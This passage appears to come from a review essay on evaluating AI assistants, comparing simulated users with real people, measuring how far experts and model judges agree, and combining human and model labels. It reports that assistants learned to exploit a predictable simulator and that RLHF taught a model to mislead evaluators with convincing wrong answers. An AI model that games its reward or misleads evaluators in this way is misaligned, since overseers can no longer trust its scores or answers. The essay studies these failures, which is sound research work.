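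They then chose 18 tasks and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To set the difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picked three tasks at each level, from no successes to five. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the error did not always go in the same direction:

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with American participants |
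|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |

Zhou and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode", while Seshadri and colleagues found that it underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks. The studies used different agents and task selections, but part of the disagreement probably comes from how they defined difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation*, the hardest tasks were the ones the agent had failed all five times with a simulated customer, so its success rate with people could only be the same or higher. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time also has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so running the simulation again would probably have produced some successes. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by setting difficulty from the average across all their simulators. The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to attribute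 to how the tasks were sorted, because a simulated success rate of 60% could have been wrong in either direction.

Whether simulated users overstate an agent's average success rate also depends on which people they are compared with. The American participants were White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Standard American English speakers, almost exactly its average with simulated users, and 39.4% of the time with AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

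Seshadri and colleagues measured how well simulation fitted each group by averaging the gap between simulated and real success rates across the difficulty levels. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was largest for AAVE speakers and Indians (18.9 points each) and smallest for speakers of Standard American English (13.0). Because the researchers selected Americans by race and dialect together, they can't say which one caused the difference. Either way, a developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed that the agent served some customers worse. Telling the simulator to be less polite improved the fit for AAVE speakers and worsened it for speakers of Standard American English.

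The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. User error may explain why some participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were satisfied with conversations that earned no reward. Someone who misreads the instructions, asks for the wrong item and gets it will be satisfied, but the database won't match the expected result.

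### Training an assistant on simulated users

A flawed simulator might still be useful for training an assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small, 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulators. They kept everything else the same, including the model judges that scored each conversation. One simulator was a model prompted to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

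Then 283 people used the assistants to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply every time. The researchers also ran WildBench, a test in which models grade answers to real users' requests:

| Comparison | Preferred by people | Wins on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 55.4% |
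| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 63.9% |

Training against the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to people, even though the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A developer watching only the training reward would have thought the training had worked very well. With the fine-tuned simulator as its user, the same assistant scored 72.9, while an assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. The first assistant had apparently learned to score well with one predictable simulator, much as a model can learn to exploit a reward model.

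Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and varied personalities helped, but did not close the gap. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding about capability. But increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. Extra capability seems useful when the simulator has human behaviour to learn from.

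This is hard to reconcile with the result for UserLM-8B, which was also trained on WildChat but scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. Playing a customer with detailed instructions is a different task from continuing an open-ended chat, and a simulator that suits one may be poor at the other. UserLM-8B sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Simulated users may also react unrealistically to a new capability, because the people in their training data were reacting to older assistants. Suh and colleagues partly checked for this with a second simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations with other assistants. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator still scored highest, at 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up. That is encouraging, but the later users were still mostly asking a chatbot for familiar things. The researchers warn that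 a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant it trains changes. A new capability is the extreme case of such a change, because no user has yet seen it.

### Customers with their own money

The participants in the τ-bench studies were ordinary people acting out a role. A participant told to return an air purifier had never bought one, and couldn't decide that the refund wasn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid.

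Chen gave a simulator each conversation up to a certain point and asked it for the customer's next message. A model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of their messages and weighing up the purchase in 21.9%, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% for simulated non-buyers.

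Chen concludes that simulators fail specifically on customers who leave without buying, but even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. The conversation so far isn't enough to predict with certainty who will buy. If half the customers with a given history are about to lose interest, a perfect simulator will produce a loss of interest half the time. Its responses will therefore show more interest than those of real non-buyers and less than those of buyers. It is more telling that the simulator overstated interest on average. That part of the error shrank to about a fifth of its original size when Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, while the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Prompting may therefore fix more of the problem than Chen suggests.

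### Simulated experts

Simulated people differed from real ones in these studies, but nearly all the participants were members of the public doing everyday tasks, so the results don't show that the real people need to be experts. Evidence about experts would have to come from simulators that play expert users, and few researchers have compared these with real experts.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose training dialogues include simulated clinicians. The simulator's questions about patient care follow roughly the mix that an earlier study recorded among primary care doctors, and it receives each case as a chart in clinical shorthand. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) prompts simulators to play users with different levels of expertise, and tells the "proficient" one that it has vast tacit knowledge from experience. That instruction may change how the model talks,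 but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

Most research on simulated expertise concerns the opposite problem, that models know too much to play beginners. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage" in simulated learners. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) reports failed attempts to get Claude and GPT-5 to play a non-expert who admits to not knowing something. Experts also need to admit uncertainty. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians and a language model interviewed the same kind of simulated patient and filled in an assessment. The clinicians left half of the fields unclear or unaddressed, far more than the model, which was more willing to commit to an answer. This is weak evidence, from only 16 interviews, but it suggests that a simulated clinician might approve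 conclusions that a real one would find premature.

The closest tests of simulated skilled users come from programming, where coding agents leave a record of what their users said. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) used 89 recorded sessions. A model listed what the user in each session had wanted, what they would accept, and what had prompted each request. The simulator used this list to respond to a new agent. A model judge rated the similarity of the simulator's replies to the real user's at 53.2 out of 100, the highest score among the simulators tested. The rating was 44.9 when the simulator had to write three replies in a row. There is no human baseline for these scores, and two programmers would also have answered differently from each other.

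*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a better match. The simulated message contained everything the real developer had asked for in 60% of cases, overlapped with the real request in 30%, and had nothing in common with it in 11%. But these figures exclude 39 of the 210 cases, in which the developer, the simulator or both had nothing substantial to say. The exclusion matters because knowing when to object is much of what a skilled user contributes.

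Kim and colleagues also tested whether simulators could distinguish good behaviour from bad. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. With their simulator, the agent avoiding those actions won 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With the other simulator designs, its lead was not statistically significant. Sixteen people who use coding agents then read simulated replays of their own sessions, and 14 changed their ranking of three agents. They found the replays informative, but the study didn't establish whether the new rankings were more accurate.

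These simulators depend on a record of what someone wanted. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026), a programming study, went further and gave its simulators the correct program. Real users' final success rate fell between those of two simulators. This is a good result, but nobody can give a simulator the correct answer when a capability has no reference outputs.

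The simulator from *SWE-Together* (2026) illustrates what may happen without such help. It works from a list of the real user's later messages and the conditions for sending each one. When a new agent did something the recorded agent had not done, often no message on the list fitted. Kim and colleagues found that the simulator then mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on, and did so at least once in 96% of the replays.

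## How far can expert judgements themselves be trusted?

Researchers usually test a model judge or a simulated user by comparing it with people, and they count any difference as the model's mistake. This assumes the people are right, and a critic of expert feedback could argue that they often aren't. When two experts give opposite verdicts on the same answer, at least one of them is wrong. Hiring more experts averages out careless mistakes but not blind spots that the whole profession shares. Experts are even less reliable on a new behaviour, because nobody has yet learned from results which signs of quality to look for. A model trained on experts' approval will also learn whatever wins approval, including a confident manner. On this view, a developer who pays a specialist $100 an hour gets one professional's habits, while a model judge would at least apply the same habits every time, at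 a fraction of the price.

The critic is largely right about disagreement among experts. The case for preferring model judges is weaker, because most of the studies supporting it measure how well the models agree with the same unreliable experts.

### What kappa and ICC measure

Two judges who toss coins will give the same yes-or-no verdict half the time, so a plain percentage makes them look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

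κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the share of items on which the judges agree, and pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose two doctors agree on 90% of a chatbot's answers. If each doctor accepts half of the answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If the chatbot is so weak that each doctor accepts only 15%, chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, and kappa is 0.155/0.255, or 0.61.

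For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates what share of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(judges) + V(rest))

V(judges) is the variation due to some judges being harsher than others, and V(rest) is all other variation, such as that from differences of taste or lapses of attention. An ICC of 1 means that all judges give identical scores, and 0 means that scores contain no information about the item. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

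Suppose one psychiatrist gives three answers scores of 5, 4 and 3, and a colleague gives the same answers 3, 2 and 1. The ICC is 0.33 because the second psychiatrist is much harsher. Yet both rank the answers the same way, so their preference data would be identical. A low ICC is therefore a more serious problem for a developer who trains on scores than for one who trains on comparisons.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

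The most striking evidence of disagreement comes from mental health, where a bad answer can lead to a death and no laboratory test can show whether an answer was good. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four chatbots write 360 answers to invented messages from people with symptoms such as hallucinations, obsessions or suicidal thoughts. Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session in which they went through the scales, scored practice examples and discussed where they differed.

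The psychiatrists' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was poor for all eight qualities. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly the answer set out the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. Over all the scores it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the answers. The psychiatrists also disagreed more where mistakes matter most. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

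In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm. B asked whether the person would seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure if it would make them close the chat. C, the strictest overall, wanted answers to allow for the user's culture and circumstances. On boundaries, C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few chatbots did, so C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A thought it was enough for an answer to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

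Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that averaging them produces a compromise that none of the three psychiatrists holds. The interviews support this, but the numbers exaggerate how much psychiatrists in general differ, because the researchers deliberately chose three with different specialities and outlooks. Much of the disagreement over boundaries also comes from some of them consistently scoring more harshly than others, as in the example above. If C had compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them, C would mostly have called ties on boundaries rather than preferring the answers that A liked least.

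### Doctors, executives and other professionals

Experts agree more on questions of fact. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 exam-style questions, with a reference answer on the screen. Agreement averaged 84% and kappa averaged 0.61. The physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from one weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one, but kappa was slightly lower for the weak model (0.62 against 0.66) because most of its answers were wrong, which made chance agreement high. The same physicians hardly agreed on how difficult each question was. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of judges, was 0.21 for those ratings.

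Business decisions have no reference answer. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on, and two of them graded each response from six models. Grading one question took about five hours. The experts ranked the responses, scored them on a general rubric, and checked them against the question writer's list of requirements.

Arnal and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between two experts was 0.34, which means they ordered about 67% of pairs the same way. An expert's own ranking, rubric scores and checklist results matched one another much better, with a tau between 0.67 and 0.77. This suggests that the experts had fairly settled opinions that differed from their colleagues', rather than answering at random.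 Their disagreements mattered less when judgements were pooled. As groups, the ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient ranked the six models in nearly the same order, although the harsh group could not clearly separate the top two.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found a similar level of agreement in work from 44 occupations, from law to journalism. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. The non-specialist contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed at about the same rate, though the professionals were judging much harder work. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time. Both rates were highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier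 to tell from an expert's. Experts may therefore disagree more as models approach their level, which is when developers most need their judgement.

Experts also disagree with themselves. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals about three months after first judging them. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell and 37.5% rose by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the test may have been very small.

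The researchers also tried to teach a small language model to score proposals as each of nine experts did. Telling the model an expert's background helped, but adding the expert's written criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may have been using tacit knowledge that their criteria left out. Lin and colleagues also suggest that the criteria may have been rationalisations, because the experts wrote them after scoring. A larger model might have made better use of the criteria.

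### Agreeing with experts and being right

If experts agree so little, a model judge doesn't have to do very well to match them. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. The best of their nine model judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, the panel of model judges was within one point of clinicians' scores at least as often as clinicians were within one point of each other's. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) looked at which of two chatbots gave the better answer to a therapy question, and compared the choices of a model judge and of individual clinicians with the choice of the majority of clinicians.

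| Study | Measure | Experts with experts | Model judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *EuroExec*, rankings | Kendall's tau | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Kappa with the majority | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| *PatientAgentBench* | Within one point | 63–93% | 79–93% |
| Beikzadeh and colleagues, overall preference | Agreement with the majority | 65.5% | 70.3% |
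| Beikzadeh and colleagues, safety | Agreement with the majority | 80.0% | 71.6% |

The therapy study shows how misleading such figures can be. On overall preference, its judge chose the newly trained chatbot in every case that the comparison counted. The judge's 70.3% agreement with clinicians is therefore the share of those cases in which most clinicians also chose that chatbot. Always picking the new chatbot without reading the responses would have produced the same score, so the judge's kappa is zero.

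A milder form of the same problem may explain the judge's lead in *EuroExec*. Arnal and colleagues call that lead an artefact of the judge exaggerating the differences between models. The judge gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. Exaggeration alone can't raise a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a judge that ranked the six models in the same order on nearly every question could match the experts fairly often without assessing each answer on its merits.

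As with *AgenticFinBench*, comparing the judge with a pooled verdict also raises its measured agreement. Suppose each expert's score is the true quality plus an equal amount of random error, so that two experts' scores correlate at 0.50. A model judge with as much random error as an expert will correlate at 0.58 with the average of the two, because averaging cancels some of the experts' errors. The choice of comparison can change the result substantially. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

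A model judge can also reach the same verdict as an expert for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at medical answers that both clinicians and model judges had called incomplete. The omissions they identified fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician cited the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model cited the lack of warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer revising such answers would make different changes depending on whether they followed the model's reasons or the clinician's. The model judges were two open models and GPT-5 Mini, so stronger ones might do better.

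Even a judge that agreed perfectly with experts, and for the same reasons, would only have learned their standard, including its faults. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on physicians' scores until it roughly matched them on three of five tasks, then used it to grade GPT-5 on difficult diagnostic cases cut off after about 40 words. GPT-5 got credit for solving 42% of the cases under a common rule that accepts the right diagnosis anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12% when the right diagnosis had to come first. Buckley and colleagues suspect that such scoring rules can reward good guesses instead of clinical reasoning. If physicians follow a lenient rule, a judge trained to copy their scores will be lenient as well.

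For the same reason, agreement figures can't show, as the critic would like, that a model judge is better than the experts. The available comparisons also leave room for models to be worse in ways that matter. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), but all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The German physicians could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise, and the typical physician's rate of declining rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash, which otherwise matched them closely, never declined in 19,000 verdicts. Refusals like the physicians' would help a developer with a new kind of output tell when a judge lacks the expertise to assess it.

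### Intuition without practice

Most of these experts were judging familiar kinds of work, so their performance may not predict how well they would judge unfamiliar work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying how firefighters and nurses use it well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for visible signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have practised there for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not. People can feel just as sure when their intuition is worthless, so confidence is no guide to its accuracy. Kahneman and Klein added that many professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work and may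 not know which parts those are.

An unprecedented behaviour fails the second condition, since nobody has had feedback on it. The reaction to AlphaGo's 37th move suggests that this matters even in an environment as regular as Go, which has fixed rules and clear results. The professionals who took the move for a mistake had played thousands of games but had seldom if ever seen a move like it. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was about one in ten thousand. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo months earlier, also found the move odd at first, but he corrected his first impression after a few minutes' thought and called the move beautiful.

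People remember AlphaGo's 37th move because the experts' first reaction to it was wrong. But in the fourth game of the same match, which Lee Sedol won, professionals took a series of AlphaGo's strange moves for mistakes, and they were right. Neither episode shows how often professionals are right to distrust a strange move.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, provide a more systematic test. Experts in language technology had earlier rated research proposals from people and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. The new study randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and writing up the results. A group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing who had proposed them. The average scores out of 10 were:

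| | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. With only 43 ideas, the final gaps are not statistically significant. However, the AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on every measure, so the experts had overrated the AI's proposals relative to the human ones.

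This fits Kahneman and Klein's account. Reviewers learn from years of human proposals that certain signs, such as a detailed plan, usually accompany a workable idea. A language model can produce those signs without the workable idea, so a rule that had served reviewers well on human proposals misled them on the model's. But the study doesn't show that they were good judges of human ideas. The average scores for human ideas held up after execution, but the scores of individual ideas before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Research gives slow and noisy feedback, so Kahneman and Klein would not have expected reviewers to predict much better.

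### Answers that persuade

The AI agent in that study was not trained to impress those reviewers. Training on human approval could make the problem worse, because it rewards wrong answers that convince people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this by having people judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after such training. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions about a text, which is worse than random guessing, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming problems. They also approved of more answers after the training, although the answers were not necessarily correct more often.

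The evaluators had only three to ten minutes for each item, so specialists with more time might have been misled less often. The model's wrong answers also misled people far less often when the researchers trained it with a more accurate reward. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against training on hasty approval than against human judgement in general.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to people's posts about distressing events, sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a therapist. As a friend, it was more likely to endorse the writer's account of who was to blame. Ordinary readers rated the two versions equally helpful. By majority vote, they noticed only 60% of the cases of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. The study did no training, but a reward based on the readers' ratings would probably not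 have taught the model to endorse less, much as ChatGPT users' ratings failed to penalise flattery in April 2025.

This finding favours experts over untrained raters, but less strongly than it first appears. The 60% covers only cases on which both annotators agreed. Their kappa on endorsement overall was 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues found that two model judges each matched the annotators' average better than that (0.63 and 0.65). They warn against concluding that the models outperformed the annotators, because the comparison was again with an average.

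### Making expert judgement more reliable

The obvious remedy is to average several experts. If their errors are independent, the ICC of an average of k experts is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With three psychiatrists and an ICC of 0.269, this formula gives 0.52, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report for their averaged scores. By the same formula, a developer would need nine psychiatrists for an average with excellent reliability (0.75 or more), and 32 for scores on boundaries. So averaging can work if there are enough psychiatrists. But reliability here means only that another panel of similar psychiatrists would arrive at a similar average. The average would still be a compromise between A's standard and C's, and averaging would not have corrected the commentators on AlphaGo, who all made the same mistake.

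Averaging is most useful for comparing whole models, as the stable ranking in *EuroExec* shows. It helps less in deciding whether a particular answer to a suicidal user is acceptable.

Jafari and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both prefer to keep the disagreement in the data. If two of three experts prefer answer A, a developer can record a 67% preference instead of a win, much as Anthropic recorded its feedback model's probabilities for Constitutional AI. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training then moves the reward model's scores for the two answers toward a gap of about 0.69, whereas an outright win would keep pushing them apart. However, two experts with firmly opposed principles produce the same 50% as two experts who don't care, so the developer also needs to record each expert's choice and reasons.

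Some disagreement between experts comes from carelessness, and developers risk treating it as principled. They can check for carelessness by giving experts the same items again after a few weeks. If an expert's verdicts change, their disagreements with other experts may be partly noise. Even when disagreement is recorded, the developer still has to choose what the chatbot does, because it can't both remind a user that it is an AI and leave the reminder out. Recording the disagreement at least makes that choice visible.

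Having experts test the work addresses the lack of feedback more directly. Reviewers who saw experimental results no longer relied on how a proposal read. But testing is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for each idea before computing costs and reviews. That is over a thousand times what each medical comparison cost in ClinAlign. It would also be wrong to test advice for a suicidal person by waiting to see what happens.

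A cheaper remedy is to ask narrower questions. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), chatbots playing emergency doctors faced simulated patients who pressed them for treatment. Two physicians read 95 of the conversations and judged whether the chatbot had given in. Their kappa was 0.94, among the highest in any of this research, and a panel of three model judges agreed with them equally well. Agreement was lower on whether the chatbot had refused appropriately, which takes more clinical judgement. Kappa was 0.90 between the physicians and 0.77 between the panel and one of them. The executives in *EuroExec* likewise agreed more on the checklist than on the general rubric, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.29.

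But someone has to choose the narrow questions, and experts may disagree about which ones to ask instead of how to answer them. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether an answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI, but they disagreed about whether the answer has to include that reminder. A developer must settle that before anyone can write the checklist.

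## How can expert and model feedback be combined when a new capability appears?

Experts are expensive and often disagree, while model judges are least dependable on outputs unlike those that people have already labelled. To combine the two, developers can send each item to whichever source will probably judge it better, use a few human labels to guide a model that labels many more, train a model on experts' verdicts until it takes over the judging, or have a model write notes for an expert who makes the decision. Researchers have tested all of these methods, though mostly on familiar tasks and often with members of the public in place of experts.

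### Sending each item to the better judge

Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a router, a program that decides which items go to people and which go to a model. The Allen Institute for AI built it in four steps:

1. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 both labelled more than 10,000 pairs of answers.
2. The researchers mixed the two sets of labels in different ways and trained a reward model on each mixture.
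3. They fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from the kinds of items that people had labelled, such as those with long prompts or two similar answers.
4. The program used the formula to compare new mixtures without training on them, and picked the one with the highest predicted score.

When a router assigned about 37% of the items to people and the rest to a model, the resulting reward model scored higher than one trained on human labels alone. Human labels helped most on moderately complex requests and those that raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that models can handle the simple requests and that the most complex ones may be just as hard for people. That makes sense for crowdworkers, but a specialist might be most useful on the most complex requests, which this router leaves to the model.

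RewardBench is also a limited measure of success. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 reward models and found that improvements from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably carry over to newer tests. A bigger difficulty is that the formula needs items labelled by both people and a model, and a new capability has none at first.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a router that starts with model labels only. It uses a reward model's scores to find the labels that are probably wrong or hard to decide, so that people can concentrate on those. But the method assumes the model's initial labels already roughly match people's preferences, which may be false for a new capability.

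The simplest router uses the model's confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which raters had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. A model with a search engine checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

| Sentences | Model correct | People correct (majority vote) |
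|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 with confidence of 62% or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |

Sending those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for these sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be a little smaller.

Tests that covered several kinds of task have been less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that routing gained only 0.4 points. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) tested 260 setups on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Even with the best routing rule for each setup, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than the better source alone.

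Groups of three online workers were right and the model Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the 3,957 items. A router that always chose correctly between the workers and the model would have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the model alone, but the real routers couldn't identify those items.

Using a judge model's confidence to decide which items experts review is particularly risky when the behaviour is new. If the judge is confident but wrong about an unfamiliar item, that item won't reach the experts who could correct the error. A developer who routes by confidence should therefore also send experts a random sample of the judge's high-confidence items.

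The number of people who label each item also matters. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that, when the aim was to estimate a group's opinion, one model estimate was about as accurate as the combined labels of three to five people. Replacing a model's label with a single person's may therefore make such data less accurate.

### Human labels as examples for a model

Liu and colleagues, who work at Skywork AI, used human labels to steer models instead of dividing the items between people and models. They started with 40 million preference pairs from public collections, many with unreliable labels. In eight rounds, fewer than 20 annotators and a group of language models worked through about a million of them:

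1. Annotators carefully labelled some of the pairs. They could use search engines and chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers call these labels "gold".
2. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from the language models and tested it on the gold ones.
3. A program looked for unlabelled pairs similar to those that the reward model had found difficult. It took eight for each gold pair that the reward model got wrong. If the reward model gave the right answer a probability p above one half, the program took 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.7 led to three.
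4. The language models labelled these new pairs. Their instructions included up to eight similar pairs with gold labels, and the program combined their verdicts.

No annotators took part after that. For the rest of the collection, the program kept labels that agreed with the reward model and had the language models judge the others. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the 26 million pairs that remained, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

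The researchers also relabelled the gold pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the original ones:

| Source of the new labels | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Model with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Model with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison is unfair to people without model tools. The original labels, which count as correct here, came from annotators who could use chatbots, and models had already checked many of the objective pairs, so the labels are easier to match with similar help. The annotators also followed model-drafted guidelines for each pair and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The retrieved examples came from the same gold set, so they may have taught the models this team's habits as well as better judgement.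 The table shows that a guided model can reproduce a team's labels well, but not that it judges better than people do.

A fairer test compares the reward models trained on each kind of label, because the benchmarks that score them don't depend on this team's labels. In an experiment on the first round, labels from models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding retrieved gold examples to model labelling improved its result by 0.9 points.

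A second experiment varied the resources given to annotators. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while labels from those who also had the guidelines, search engines and chatbots improved it by 3.2 points. Labels from people alone or models alone helped little, and the best labels came from people who used models as tools.

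The annotators were not specialists in every subject they judged, and each pair cost only $0.10 to $0.70. For a new capability, retrieval is probably the weak point. The program can always find the most similar gold pairs, but if none of them resembles the new behaviour, they may mislead the model.

### A verifier that took over from experts

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, removed people from the labelling of new data altogether. DeepSeek wanted to train a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean can't check directly. The researchers first used experts to train a verifier:

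1. Mathematical experts gave model-written proofs a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.
3. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. Experts therefore scored the analyses as well, and a second model learned from those scores to check whether the alleged flaws were real.
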